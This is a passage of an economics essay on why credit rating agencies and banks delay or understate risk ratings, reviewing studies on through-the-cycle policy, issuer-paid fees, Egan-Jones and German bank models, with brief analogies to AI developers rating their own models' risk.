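Agency ratings change less often than grades based on a company's current condition, which many banks assign to their own borrowers. *What's in the Trend* (Panaretou, Pawlina and Zhai, 2022) cites a comparison by Carey and Hrycay in which 80–90% of companies kept their agency rating for a year, while only 40–50% kept a current-condition grade. Default risk can also be estimated from share prices, since a company whose shares are worth little compared with its debts is probably close to default. Share prices change every day, so the estimate does too. Kealhofer and colleagues built a synthetic rating this way, and agency ratings changed much less often than it did.

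The faster measure isn't always right, since share prices also fall over troubles that soon pass.

Researchers also look for runs of rating changes in the same direction. If one downgrade makes another more likely, the agency may not have reacted fully the first time. Panaretou and colleagues note that several studies have found such runs, and that they are more common for downgrades than for upgrades.

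But the economy can also produce runs of downgrades. Kalkbrener and Packham (2024), in *A Markov approach to credit rating migration conditional on economic states*, model a company's rating together with the state of the economy. In their model, the current rating and the current state of the economy are enough to forecast what comes next, but the rating alone is enough only under restrictive conditions. Two bad years in a row can therefore bring two downgrades in a row, even if the agency never delays a downgrade.

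### How much the agencies' own policy explains

The agencies say that they rate "through the cycle." In practice, they try to ignore temporary ups and downs in a company's finances and change a rating only when the lasting part of its risk has moved substantially.

Altman and Rijken (2004), in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability*, compared agency ratings with scoring models, which estimate default risk from a company's accounts, market value, size and age. The agencies' long-term view of default risk explained only some of the stability of their ratings, and their policy on when to change a rating mattered more. The follow-up paper, *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness* (2005), gives detailed figures for 1,629 companies that S&P rated between 1981 and 2001.

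Every quarter, Altman and Rijken ranked the companies by their model scores and gave out the same number of each grade as S&P had, so that they could compare how often companies changed grade under each system. One model predicted default within a year and relied most on the value of a company's shares relative to its debts. Another, which imitated S&P's grades, gave more weight to size and past profits, much like a model that predicted only defaults five to six years ahead. This similarity suggests that S&P does take a long view.

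About 40% of companies changed grade in a given quarter under the one-year model, and 27% did under the model that imitated S&P's long view. S&P changed only 5.6% of its ratings per quarter, so the long view explains less than half of the gap between the one-year model and S&P.

Altman and Rijken closed the gap by adding a simple rule to the second model. Let g be the difference, in notches, between a company's current rating and the one its finances now justify. The agency does nothing until g exceeds 1.8. It then moves the rating by

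0.7 × g for a rating downgrade, or 0.6 × g for a rating upgrade

The agency keeps a company's rating unchanged if its finances have slipped by 1.5 notches. If they slip by two, the agency lowers the rating by 1.4 notches and leaves the other 0.6 for later. Real ratings move in whole notches, so these figures describe averages. With this rule, the model changed 5.4% of its ratings per quarter, almost the same share as S&P did.

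How much each part reduces rating changes is uncertain. *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) estimates that the whole approach makes a rating change 3.5 times less likely and attributes the effect equally to both parts. The figures above imply that a change is about seven times less likely, mostly because of the rule on changes.

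Partial adjustment also explains why rating changes come in runs. S&P's first move was usually too small, and the rest came later. In the two years after a change, its ratings drifted about another 0.3 notches in the same direction. The plain model ratings, which adjusted fully each quarter, showed no lasting drift.

To measure the delay, Altman and Rijken looked at the two years on either side of each S&P rating change and found when the model's rating had completed half its change. S&P lagged the model by about half a year on downgrades and nine months on upgrades. For downgrades, ignoring temporary trouble added about 0.4 years to the delay, and the cautious rule added another 0.3. S&P made up almost 0.2 years of that, perhaps because its analysts watch troubled companies more closely.

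S&P lowers ratings slightly sooner than a model that follows its policy, but this doesn't rule out favoritism. Altman and Rijken chose the 1.8-notch threshold and the 70% adjustment because these values best reproduced S&P's behavior. If S&P waited partly to please its clients, the threshold already includes that wait, so we can't use the rule to determine why S&P delays.

Rating agencies say they change ratings slowly because investors want stability. In January 2002, Moody's considered lowering ratings by several notches at once after bad news, and completing reviews in weeks instead of months. It consulted investors, companies and financial authorities, reported that investors valued the current stability, and dropped the idea. Altman and Rijken point out that a survey from about the same time found investors dissatisfied with how slowly ratings changed. In an earlier survey, 70% of investors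 wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in risk, even if the agency might reverse the rating change within a year. Some of the companies Moody's consulted presumably paid for its ratings, but that doesn't show that their views determined its decision.

Keeping ratings stable makes them less accurate at predicting defaults, at least in the short term. Altman and Rijken score ratings from 0% for a random ranking of companies to 100% for one that puts every defaulter at the bottom. Looking one year ahead, S&P's ratings scored 6 points below a model that used both short-term and long-term risk. S&P's through-the-cycle approach lowered its score by 8 points, and its better information raised it by 2. Looking six years ahead, S&P scored about a point higher than the model. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, also find that through-the-cycle ratings are more stable at first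 but predict defaults less well and are prone to sudden large falls.

These comparisons leave out outlooks and watchlists, which makes the agencies look somewhat slower than they are. An agency may have used one of these to warn investors months before it changed the rating.

### Enron, Lehman Brothers and the typical default

Critics of slow ratings often cite Enron, which failed in December 2001, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008. Both still had investment-grade ratings within a week of filing for bankruptcy. According to S&P Global Ratings, each was the largest rated company to default that year, Enron with about $11 billion of debt and Lehman with about $144 billion.

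Only about 0.5% of the companies that defaulted in S&P's records were rated investment grade at the time. The median defaulter was rated B+ seven years before default, B– nine months before and CCC about a month before. S&P has therefore warned of serious risk for years before most companies fail, although it may still make the last few downgrades late.

A list of famous failures also leaves out the companies that recovered. To judge whether an agency waited too long with Enron, one would need to look at every company that seemed equally weak in the autumn of 2001. If most of them survived, waiting may have been a reasonable policy despite going badly wrong in this case, but if most failed, the agency should have acted sooner.

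Financial companies may be a partial exception, because they can collapse quickly. Their median rating seven years before default was BBB–, four notches above that of other companies. SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, was still BBB a year before it defaulted in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The agency may have missed weaknesses in the bank's finances, or the bank might have survived if its depositors had stayed calm. We can't tell which from the date of a rating change, and much the same is true of Lehman.

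### Good news comes later than bad

If agencies mainly wanted to please the companies that pay them, they would be quick to raise ratings and slow to lower them. This is the first of the four tests for delay caused by conflicts of interest, and the evidence mostly shows the opposite. Altman and Rijken found that S&P was slower to raise ratings than to lower them, and that it adjusted ratings less fully when raising them.

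Anastasiou, Ballis and colleagues (2025), in *Stickiness in Bank Credit Ratings*, find a much larger difference. They studied more than 750 banks in 59 countries from 1988 to 2015 and estimated how much Moody's, S&P and Fitch delay upgrades and downgrades. Upgrades were stickier at all three agencies, on average 3.5 times as sticky as downgrades, with the biggest differences at Moody's and Fitch. This ratio does not give the delay in months. Ratings from Moody's and Fitch were also more persistent in general, especially for highly rated banks.

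Anastasiou and colleagues also found what they call "pre-downgrade conservatism," in which agencies rated banks more conservatively just before downgrading them. The agencies seem to have become stricter as trouble approached, whereas an agency protecting a client would be expected to keep its rating high for as long as possible.

In a 2025 study, Panaretou and colleagues found a similar pattern in corporate ratings from 1985 to 2015. They used a model in which neighboring grades overlap, so an agency changes a company's rating only once the company has moved far enough into the next grade's range. Over the period, agencies' standards for raising a rating became stricter, while their standards for lowering one hardly changed. Average ratings therefore fell even though the companies' measured credit quality improved slightly. Sifodaskalakis had reported the same for banks in *Essays in Bank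 Credit Ratings* (2020), but he also co-wrote the 2025 study, so the two findings are not independent.

Anastasiou and colleagues suggest that the agencies are protecting their reputations and trying to avoid a regulatory backlash. An agency faces angry investors and perhaps new rules if a bank fails with a high rating, but hardly anyone outside the bank notices if a sound bank waits an extra year for a better one. Self-interest therefore makes the agency slow to upgrade banks, even though they are its clients. The study also found that rating behavior shifted around the 2008 financial crisis, when reputational and regulatory pressures were especially strong.

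An AI developer may feel much less of this pressure, because its mistakes are less likely to come to light than a bank's failure.

The bank study makes it hard to believe that agencies simply time their rating changes to suit their clients, but they can also favor clients by setting easier standards. In the same thesis, Sifodaskalakis found that Moody's and S&P loosened their standards for banks before the 2008 crisis and tightened them afterwards, which fits the theory that inflated ratings are most likely in a boom. An agency could rate a bank too highly in 2005 and still be quicker to lower that rating than to raise it.

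A generous initial rating can even make an agency look slow to upgrade. Suppose a bank deserves a BBB but starts with an A. If its finances later improve enough to justify the A, the agency has no reason to change the rating. Researchers who looked only at changes would see the bank improve without an upgrade, and might mistake this for caution by the agency.

### What timing can show about motive

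Timing data can show that ratings lag behind other measures of risk, roughly by how much, and whether they take longer to reflect good news or bad news. The data are much weaker evidence of why an agency waited.

Altman and Rijken report delays of nine months for rating upgrades and six for downgrades. The shorter delay for downgrades doesn't prove that agencies make them as promptly as they should. Suppose an agency with no conflict of interest would take nine months to raise a rating but only three to lower one, because it fears missing a default more than missing a recovery. If it also wanted to please its clients and so delayed each downgrade by another three months, its delays would be nine months and six. An agency that had no such motive but worried a little more about having to reverse its rating changes could produce the same figures.

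*State dependence and stickiness of sovereign credit ratings* (Dimitrakopoulos and Kolossiatis, 2016) uses statistics to distinguish three reasons why Moody's may keep a country's rating the same. The previous rating may itself influence the next one, the country may have lasting features that the data miss, or the effects of a shock may take time to fade. Only the first means that Moody's is holding on to an old rating. Even then, the statistics can't show whether it does so out of caution, out of habit, or to avoid upsetting the government it rates.

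Inspectors have found direct evidence of motive. GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* reports that SEC examiners found an agency delaying downgrades on several structured finance deals. It was giving the issuers time to restructure the deals so that it would not have to lower the ratings. If the restructuring worked, the public record would show no downgrade, and a study of rating dates could not detect the delay.

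The same would be true of a developer that held back a risk assessment while it changed a model or its safeguards. Outsiders would also have no equivalent of Altman and Rijken's scoring models to indicate when the level should have changed. To learn why the developer waited, they would need to see its dated test results and the internal discussions about what to do with them.

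## Whether payment by the rated company causes the delay

If fees from borrowers cause the delay, an agency that sells its ratings to investors should react sooner to bad news about the same companies, without raising many more false alarms.

### Issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies side by side

In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers rather than by the companies it rates. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk. Moody's prefers stable ratings, which would make it slow regardless of who paid, so Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for that preference and found that Moody's still lagged. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by their risk of default, so it had not gained speed by giving up accuracy.

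This removes caution as a full explanation, but two agencies can differ in their methods and staff as well as in who pays them. More comparisons would help, and most of the others involve a single firm, Egan-Jones, a small American agency that also sells its ratings to investors. In data from 1999 to 2002, Egan-Jones moved ahead of Moody's by one to four months on rating downgrades and by up to six months on rating upgrades. (The company's own web page, Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, prefers a figure of "up to 237 days," which describes the longest leads.)

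Egan-Jones' lead was longer for upgrades than for downgrades. This counts against the theory that fees cause the delay, because an agency trying to please borrowers would be slow only to downgrade them. Some of the gap must therefore come from a general difference in how readily the two agencies change ratings.

Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, compared Egan-Jones with all three large agencies over a longer period. They tested whether one agency's recent rating changes helped predict another's, beyond what the second agency's own recent changes did. If downgrades by Egan-Jones help predict downgrades by Moody's, and the reverse isn't true, Egan-Jones leads Moody's.

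Earlier studies, which used data only up to June 2002, had found that. In the working paper, Berwart and colleagues (2013) use data up to December 2007 and report that a downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by the other agencies more likely for up to six months, but that a downgrade by the others also made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four months. Egan-Jones was still usually first to raise a rating.

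Borrowers paid the large agencies throughout, so payment can't explain why the lead shrank. Scrutiny had increased, though: after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed, in 2002 Congress ordered the SEC to examine the agencies, and in 2006 it gave the SEC power to oversee them. Berwart and colleagues also estimated from the data when the relationship between each pair of agencies shifted. The dates differ between pairs, but all follow changes in regulation.

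A test of relative speed can't show whether the large agencies sped up or Egan-Jones slowed down. Berwart and colleagues cite work by Cheng and Neamtiu that suggests the large agencies sped up, since it found them lowering the ratings of defaulting bonds earlier after 2002. An agency that can speed up without changing its fees had probably been slower than it needed to be, but this doesn't show whether it had been protecting clients or was just complacent.

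The large agencies were also less cautious about changing an outlook than about changing a rating. Berwart and colleagues attribute this to the official standing of ratings, which regulations and loan contracts cite much more often than they cite outlooks. But a worse outlook harms the client less than a worse rating, so an agency that wanted to spare its clients would behave the same way.

### What the faster agency gives up

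Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman, who first documented Egan-Jones' lead over Moody's, attributed it to the two agencies selling different products and did not blame fees. LaPlante (2005) reports their reasoning in an article for Stanford's business school: institutions that have to sell a bond once it becomes junk don't want a rating that drops with every bad week in the market, whereas active traders want the latest view. In their data, Egan-Jones' ratings followed share and bond prices more closely, while Moody's were better at predicting default.

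If Moody's is slow because regulations rely on its ratings, Egan-Jones should have slowed down once regulations could rely on its ratings too, which began in December 2007, when the SEC certified it as a nationally recognized agency. Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, compared Egan-Jones with Moody's before and after certification. Egan-Jones remained faster and still treated good and bad news more evenly. They conclude that the source of an agency's income matters more than its official status. This is a good test, but certification may not have changed Egan-Jones' customers much, and a small agency that had built its name on speed had a strong reason to stay fast.

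*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) measures a drawback of speed by comparing Egan-Jones with S&P, Moody's and Fitch in turn. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it was also more likely to reverse a change. Löffler's model would predict this pattern for an agency that requires a smaller margin before it changes a rating. The three issuer-paid agencies behaved much like one another.

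Egan-Jones was no more accurate overall. S&P's ratings were both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones', while Fitch's were more lenient and at best about as accurate. Klement's *Are issuer paid ratings really better* describes how Qin and Zhou compared the defaults each agency warned of in advance with its false alarms. At the same rate of false alarms, S&P warned of more defaults than Egan-Jones did, both one year and three years ahead.

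Rapid Ratings beat Moody's on accuracy, but Egan-Jones did not beat S&P. Differences between individual agencies seem to matter at least as much as how they charge. The evidence that investor-paid agencies are faster is more consistent, although it rests on thousands of ratings from only two of them.

Payment may still explain some of Egan-Jones' speed, because customers who trade bonds will pay for a rating that changes quickly. If so, the large agencies are slower partly because of what their customers value, even if no analyst has softened bad news for a client. Payment would then affect timing, but not through the conflict of interest that matters for AI developers.

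### When S&P began to charge borrowers

Comparing one agency before and after a change in who pays it gives better evidence than comparing two agencies, because much else about the agency stays the same. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses such a change from the 1970s. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment arrangements.

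Jiang and colleagues looked at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, S&P rated bonds lower on average than Moody's did. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A recession or a change in the bond market should have affected both agencies, so the comparison largely rules out such causes. The average increase was equivalent to moving about one bond in five up a whole rating category. It saved borrowers roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year on a typical bond in the sample.

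S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply adopted a more lenient method in 1974, ratings should have risen more widely.

The study shows that fees can affect an agency's judgment, but it covers only the first rating of a new bond, so it has no data on delays. Applying it to timing requires assuming that an agency that is generous in its first rating will also be generous when it decides whether to act on bad news. The economic theory gives good reason to expect this, but the bank studies found that agencies lowered ratings faster than they raised them, so the assumption isn't safe.

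More recent comparisons of S&P with Egan-Jones support the same conclusion as the 1974 switch. Strobl and Xia, whose conclusions Egan-Jones reproduces on its page, found in 2012 that S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did when S&P's conflict of interest was severe, for instance when the company had a lot of short-term debt or had used S&P for few of its past bonds. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* adds that the companies S&P rated higher than Egan-Jones did were riskier than others in the same S&P category. Honest differences of opinion between the two agencies would produce this pattern less reliably.

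### What a rival does to a slow rater

An agency can also come under pressure from a rival while its fees stay the same. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, examined how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones started rating a company that S&P already covered. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014), the sample has 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011. S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to a company's risk of default, which Xia estimated from its share price and debts. Share prices also fell further when S&P announced a downgrade, which suggests that the downgrades gave investors more new information.

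S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones' rating was lower than its own. If S&P had been using its rival's ratings as information, it should have responded to higher ones too. A lower public rating from a rival is more embarrassing than a higher one, because investors can later ask why S&P missed what a smaller agency saw.

S&P might also have improved partly because companies were telling everyone more. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers voluntarily disclose more bad news once Egan-Jones covers their company. Another possibility is that Egan-Jones, which chose which companies to cover and when, picked ones whose troubles were about to become more visible. Xia used three further methods to establish that the coverage itself made the difference, but none of them can fully separate the effect of embarrassment from that of better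 information.

A rival that borrowers pay may have the opposite effect. Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007, and its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study Moody's and S&P between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less well. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, and 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

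Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, so it seems unlikely that default was harder to predict there. They suggest that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect it. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the result. After accounting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

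Neither study measures delay directly. *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) comes closer, reporting that when S&P had a larger share of the market, its ratings were stricter and reflected bad news sooner. S&P also missed fewer defaults but issued more false warnings. This fits Becker and Milbourn's explanation and means that an issuer-paid agency can be prompt if it has a valuable reputation and little fear of losing clients.

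### Loans whose interest depends on the rating

None of these comparisons can show how much a given downgrade would have hurt the client. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied a market in which the cost is written into a contract. Some company loans include a grid that sets an interest rate for each credit rating or group of ratings, so the interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's credit rating falls.

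In February 2005, Walt Disney took out a loan of this kind for up to $2.25 billion. It paid a margin over LIBOR, then a standard benchmark interest rate. Its grid included the following steps.

| Rating downgrade | Margin before | Margin after | Extra interest a year, if fully borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA– to A+ | 0.115% | 0.13% | $337,500 |
| A+ to A | 0.13% | 0.13% | None |
| A to A– | 0.13% | 0.14% | $225,000 |

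Each of these downgrades is one notch. An agency that cared only about credit risk would ignore the last column, and the large agencies state in their guidelines that they rate borrowers without considering how the rating will affect them.

Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 such loans to 510 borrowers, made between 2000 and 2016. A one-notch downgrade would typically have cost the borrower about $520,000 a year in extra interest. In an average quarter, the agencies lowered 2.57% of the ratings. When the extra interest was higher by one standard deviation, roughly 0.12 percentage points, the chance of a downgrade was lower by 0.67 percentage points, or about 26%. With the same difference in interest, the downgrades that did happen came about 155 days later.

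Herpfer and Maturana mostly compared the same borrower at different times, so it doesn't matter much that some companies are safer than others. In a stricter version, they compared the same loan at different times. Within a loan, the grid stays the same, but the cost of the next downgrade changes as the borrower moves along it. The effect was about twice as large as in the first comparison.

Several details suggest that the agencies were protecting clients. They were more reluctant to downgrade when their own rating, rather than another agency's, determined the interest rate, and when the client was likely to be profitable. When the interest rate depended on the borrower's accounts instead of its rating, a steeper grid made no difference to the ratings.

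Herpfer and Maturana also tried to rule out innocent explanations. The pattern appeared even among companies hit by a steep fall in commodity prices, which everyone could see, so it does not seem to depend on borrowers hiding bad news more carefully when a downgrade would be expensive. Borrowers facing an expensive downgrade did not go on to do better than others, as they might have if their managers had known that better times were coming. Their borrowing also showed no sign that they had cut their debts to avoid the downgrade. Companies facing a more expensive downgrade were closer to default than others with the same rating, as one would expect if their ratings were too high.

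Manso's model, in which the higher interest after a downgrade itself weakens the borrower, is unlikely to explain an agency's reluctance to downgrade in most of the sample. About 93% of the observations were at investment grade and the average loan was over $900 million, so an extra half a million dollars a year is very unlikely to push such a borrower into default. The pattern also wasn't confined to companies near the junk boundary, where a downgrade does the most harm.

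The banks that made these loans apparently knew about the inflated ratings, since they charged a margin over LIBOR that was about 6% higher where the potential cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell such loans and sold them sooner. The funds that bought them demanded much less compensation for the risk that a rating was inflated. The pattern was stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after S&P and Moody's settled government cases over their mortgage ratings.

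This part of the bond market is the closest to the situation of an AI developer with a safety framework. The cost of each level is written down in advance, and the rater knows it when it decides. The cost also varies between boundaries for reasons that have little to do with how hard each boundary is to assess. Similarly, OpenAI's High level requires less of the company for self-improvement than for biology.

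The agencies were more reluctant to act when their own decision would trigger the burden and when the client was more valuable. Both conditions always apply to a developer, because it sets its own risk level and is in effect its own most valuable client. But a developer that takes its framework seriously will also see the added safety as a reason to raise the level.

### Investor-paid agencies have clients too

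The ratings of investor-paid agencies don't necessarily show when an honest rater would have acted, because investors have a stake in the rating. An investor who already owns a bond gains from a high rating, and one who has bet against it gains from a low one.

In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official status. Egan-Jones had said that it didn't know whether its subscribers were betting for or against particular securities, but its staff knew some clients' positions, and on at least three occasions someone told Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, about them. This does not prove that Egan-Jones changed a rating to suit a client.

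An experiment suggests that payment by the rated company could have caused the delay. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Tang, Peytcheva and Li asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts. Each student received the output of a rating model for two companies, one safer and one riskier, and learned whether an important client would gain or lose if the companies did well. Students gave higher ratings when the client stood to gain and lower ones when it stood to lose. The bias was smaller when they believed that the company's other investors were sophisticated. Students are not professional analysts with a reputation to defend, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but its direction is consistent with the concern that raters favor their clients' interests.

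Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, examined Egan-Jones' actual ratings and found that the agency tended to raise the ratings of bonds that paid more interest. Some investors want the income from risky bonds without holding the extra capital that regulations require, and a higher rating allows this. This may partly explain why Egan-Jones was quick to upgrade bonds. If so, its early upgrades are a poor standard for judging how late Moody's was.

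Egan-Jones's earlier downgrades are harder to dismiss as bias. Clients who owned the bonds would have wanted it to wait, and only those betting against the bonds would have wanted it to hurry. Because clients' interests conflict, bias probably makes investor-paid ratings less reliable without making them consistently early. The higher rate of reversals is a more serious objection, because an agency that quickly lowers every doubtful rating will be early for the companies that do fail.

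*The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) notes that issuer-paid ratings have survived decades of complaints, which suggests that they bring some benefit. One may be that anyone can read them for free. Investor-paid ratings have survived alongside them, so the benefit doesn't always outweigh the drawbacks.

### How much of the delay payment explains

For an ordinary borrower, fees probably explain a small part of the delay. In Altman and Rijken's study, S&P's through-the-cycle policy was enough to explain its half-year lag on downgrades. Before the 2002 reforms, Egan-Jones downgraded borrowers one to four months earlier than Moody's. Part of that lead came from Egan-Jones' greater willingness to reverse its ratings, so fees might account for a few weeks to two or three months of delay in those years, and less once regulators were paying attention. This estimate is rough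 because the studies measure delay against different standards, and it would be too low if the agencies adopted their cautious rules partly to please borrowers.

Fees matter much more when a downgrade would cost a client money directly. In those cases, a moderate increase in the cost was associated with five more months of delay, nearly as long as S&P's whole lag behind Altman and Rijken's model. But borrowers paid for all the ratings in Herpfer and Maturana's sample, so we can use it to estimate how delay grows with the cost of a downgrade, but not to detect any delay that all paying clients receive.

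The five-month figure doesn't transfer to AI. It comes from costs of around half a million dollars a year, and nobody has measured the delay when the next level could halt a company's main product. Delay might grow in proportion to the cost, or it might level off because a long delay is harder to hide. The loan evidence suggests examining the costliest levels separately. A developer may be prompt with nine levels that cost it little and late with the tenth, so its average speed would be a poor guide to the level that matters most.

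## Banks that rate their own loans and inspectors paid by the factories they inspect

Like a developer that rates its own models, a bank that rates its own loans bears the burden of a high estimate. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a formula set by regulators converts the bank's estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year into a risk weight. The bank must fund 8% of the weighted loan with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives a typical example. If the bank estimates a company's chance of default at 0.38%, the risk weight is 65%, and the bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 it lends without collateral. If it estimates 0.54%, it needs €6.09.

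A bank gains a little from every small reduction in a risk estimate, while an AI developer gains only if the reduction keeps a model below a threshold. A similar bias at an AI company should therefore appear mainly in its ratings of models close to a threshold.

### German banks and the defaults that followed

Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to use their own risk models, and those 45 made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. While a portfolio awaited approval, the bank still reported its estimates of default risk, but they didn't affect its capital requirement. A company that borrowed from two banks might therefore have two risk estimates, only one of which affected the lender's capital requirement. Both banks were trying to predict the same event, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of a company's loans.

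Behn and colleagues compared banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year, from 2008 to 2012. The estimates were 22–29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

| | Estimate sets the bank's capital | Estimate has no effect on capital yet |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
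| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Defaults exceeded the estimates used to set capital requirements in all five years, through both a recession and a recovery. Poor modeling probably wasn't the reason, because supervisors had tended to approve the best models first, and those models predicted which borrowers would default more accurately, even though their estimates were too low. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk, although Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small share of the loans.

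The bias was largest where it saved the most capital. Under the formula, required capital rises fastest with estimated risk for the safest borrowers, so lowering their estimates slightly saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times what the banks had reported. Honest errors would produce part of this pattern, because a group chosen for its low estimates will include many that are too low by accident. But honest errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and those were too low. With accurate estimates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

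Another comparison sorts the banks by capital, which avoids the problem of accidental errors. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year. Banks with capital ratios above 16.7% did not underestimate defaults.

The bias appeared in new loans; banks did not openly lower their old estimates when a portfolio moved to the new system. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers, but do not accuse them of fraud. They also consider a more innocent explanation, in which the bank whose model gives the lowest risk estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan.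 That may have happened too, but it doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates.

Supervisors have difficulty catching a low estimate of a new loan's risk because they have no earlier estimate to compare it with. The same problem arises with each new AI model, since a developer can make a low first estimate instead of publicly lowering an old one.

The supervisors who approved the German models examined them one at a time, although many banks had more than 100, and each model had too few defaults to prove a bias. They also couldn't see the interest rates. Regulators have since agreed on minimum values for the estimates and a limit on how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site inspections and around 100 staff.

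### Several banks, one borrower

When several banks share a large loan, American regulators collect each bank's estimate of its risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans and credit lines between 2010 and 2013. It compares each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

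Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of default risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated chance of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower, or a tenth of the figure for a typical loan. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks short of capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the capital a bank needs for a typical portfolio by about a third.

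The link between low capital and low risk estimates also held when Plosser and Santos followed the same bank over time, so lasting differences in banks' attitudes to risk can't fully explain it. The link was weaker for loans to publicly traded companies, where outsiders know more and the bank has less room for judgment. Risk estimates from banks with little capital were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged. These banks seem to have set rates using information that they left out of their reports to regulators.

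This comparison shows that some banks' estimates were lower than other banks', but not that they were wrong, because the banks with more capital might have been too cautious. The German study addresses this problem by using actual defaults, although it covers different banks and loans.

The two studies also differ on where the bias is greatest. In Germany it was strongest for the safest borrowers, while in the United States the effect of capital was strongest for the riskiest. Both sets of researchers explain their result by the shape of the same capital formula. Behn and colleagues reason that a small reduction in the risk estimate saves the most capital on a safe loan, so banks should focus on safe loans. Plosser and Santos reason that a risky loan needs a larger reduction to save the same amount. Both results can be right, partly because the German study mostly measures the bias in proportion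 to the estimate and the American one measures it in percentage points. Still, finding either pattern is weaker support for the theory because it can explain both.

Not all disagreement between banks comes from their incentives. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found that nine banks' default estimates for shared loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, also links disagreement over shared borrowers to differences between the banks' credit models. Two developers that reach different conclusions about similar AI models might likewise just be using different tests.

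### Trading losses when capital is short

Banks also estimate the risk of the securities they trade. The usual measure, value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators require the bank to hold capital equal to three times its own figure for a ten-day period. A bank that reports $100 million must hold $300 million, and it can hold $60 million less by reporting $80 million.

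If a bank estimates its trading risk accurately, its losses should exceed the estimate about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky its trading is. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often this happened at large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The average over 497 quarterly reports was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it, from 2007 to 2009.

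Sudden market falls can account for much of that increase, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and controlled for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, bringing the total to about three times the usual number. The relationship was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so banks' own figures were least reliable when regulators most needed them.

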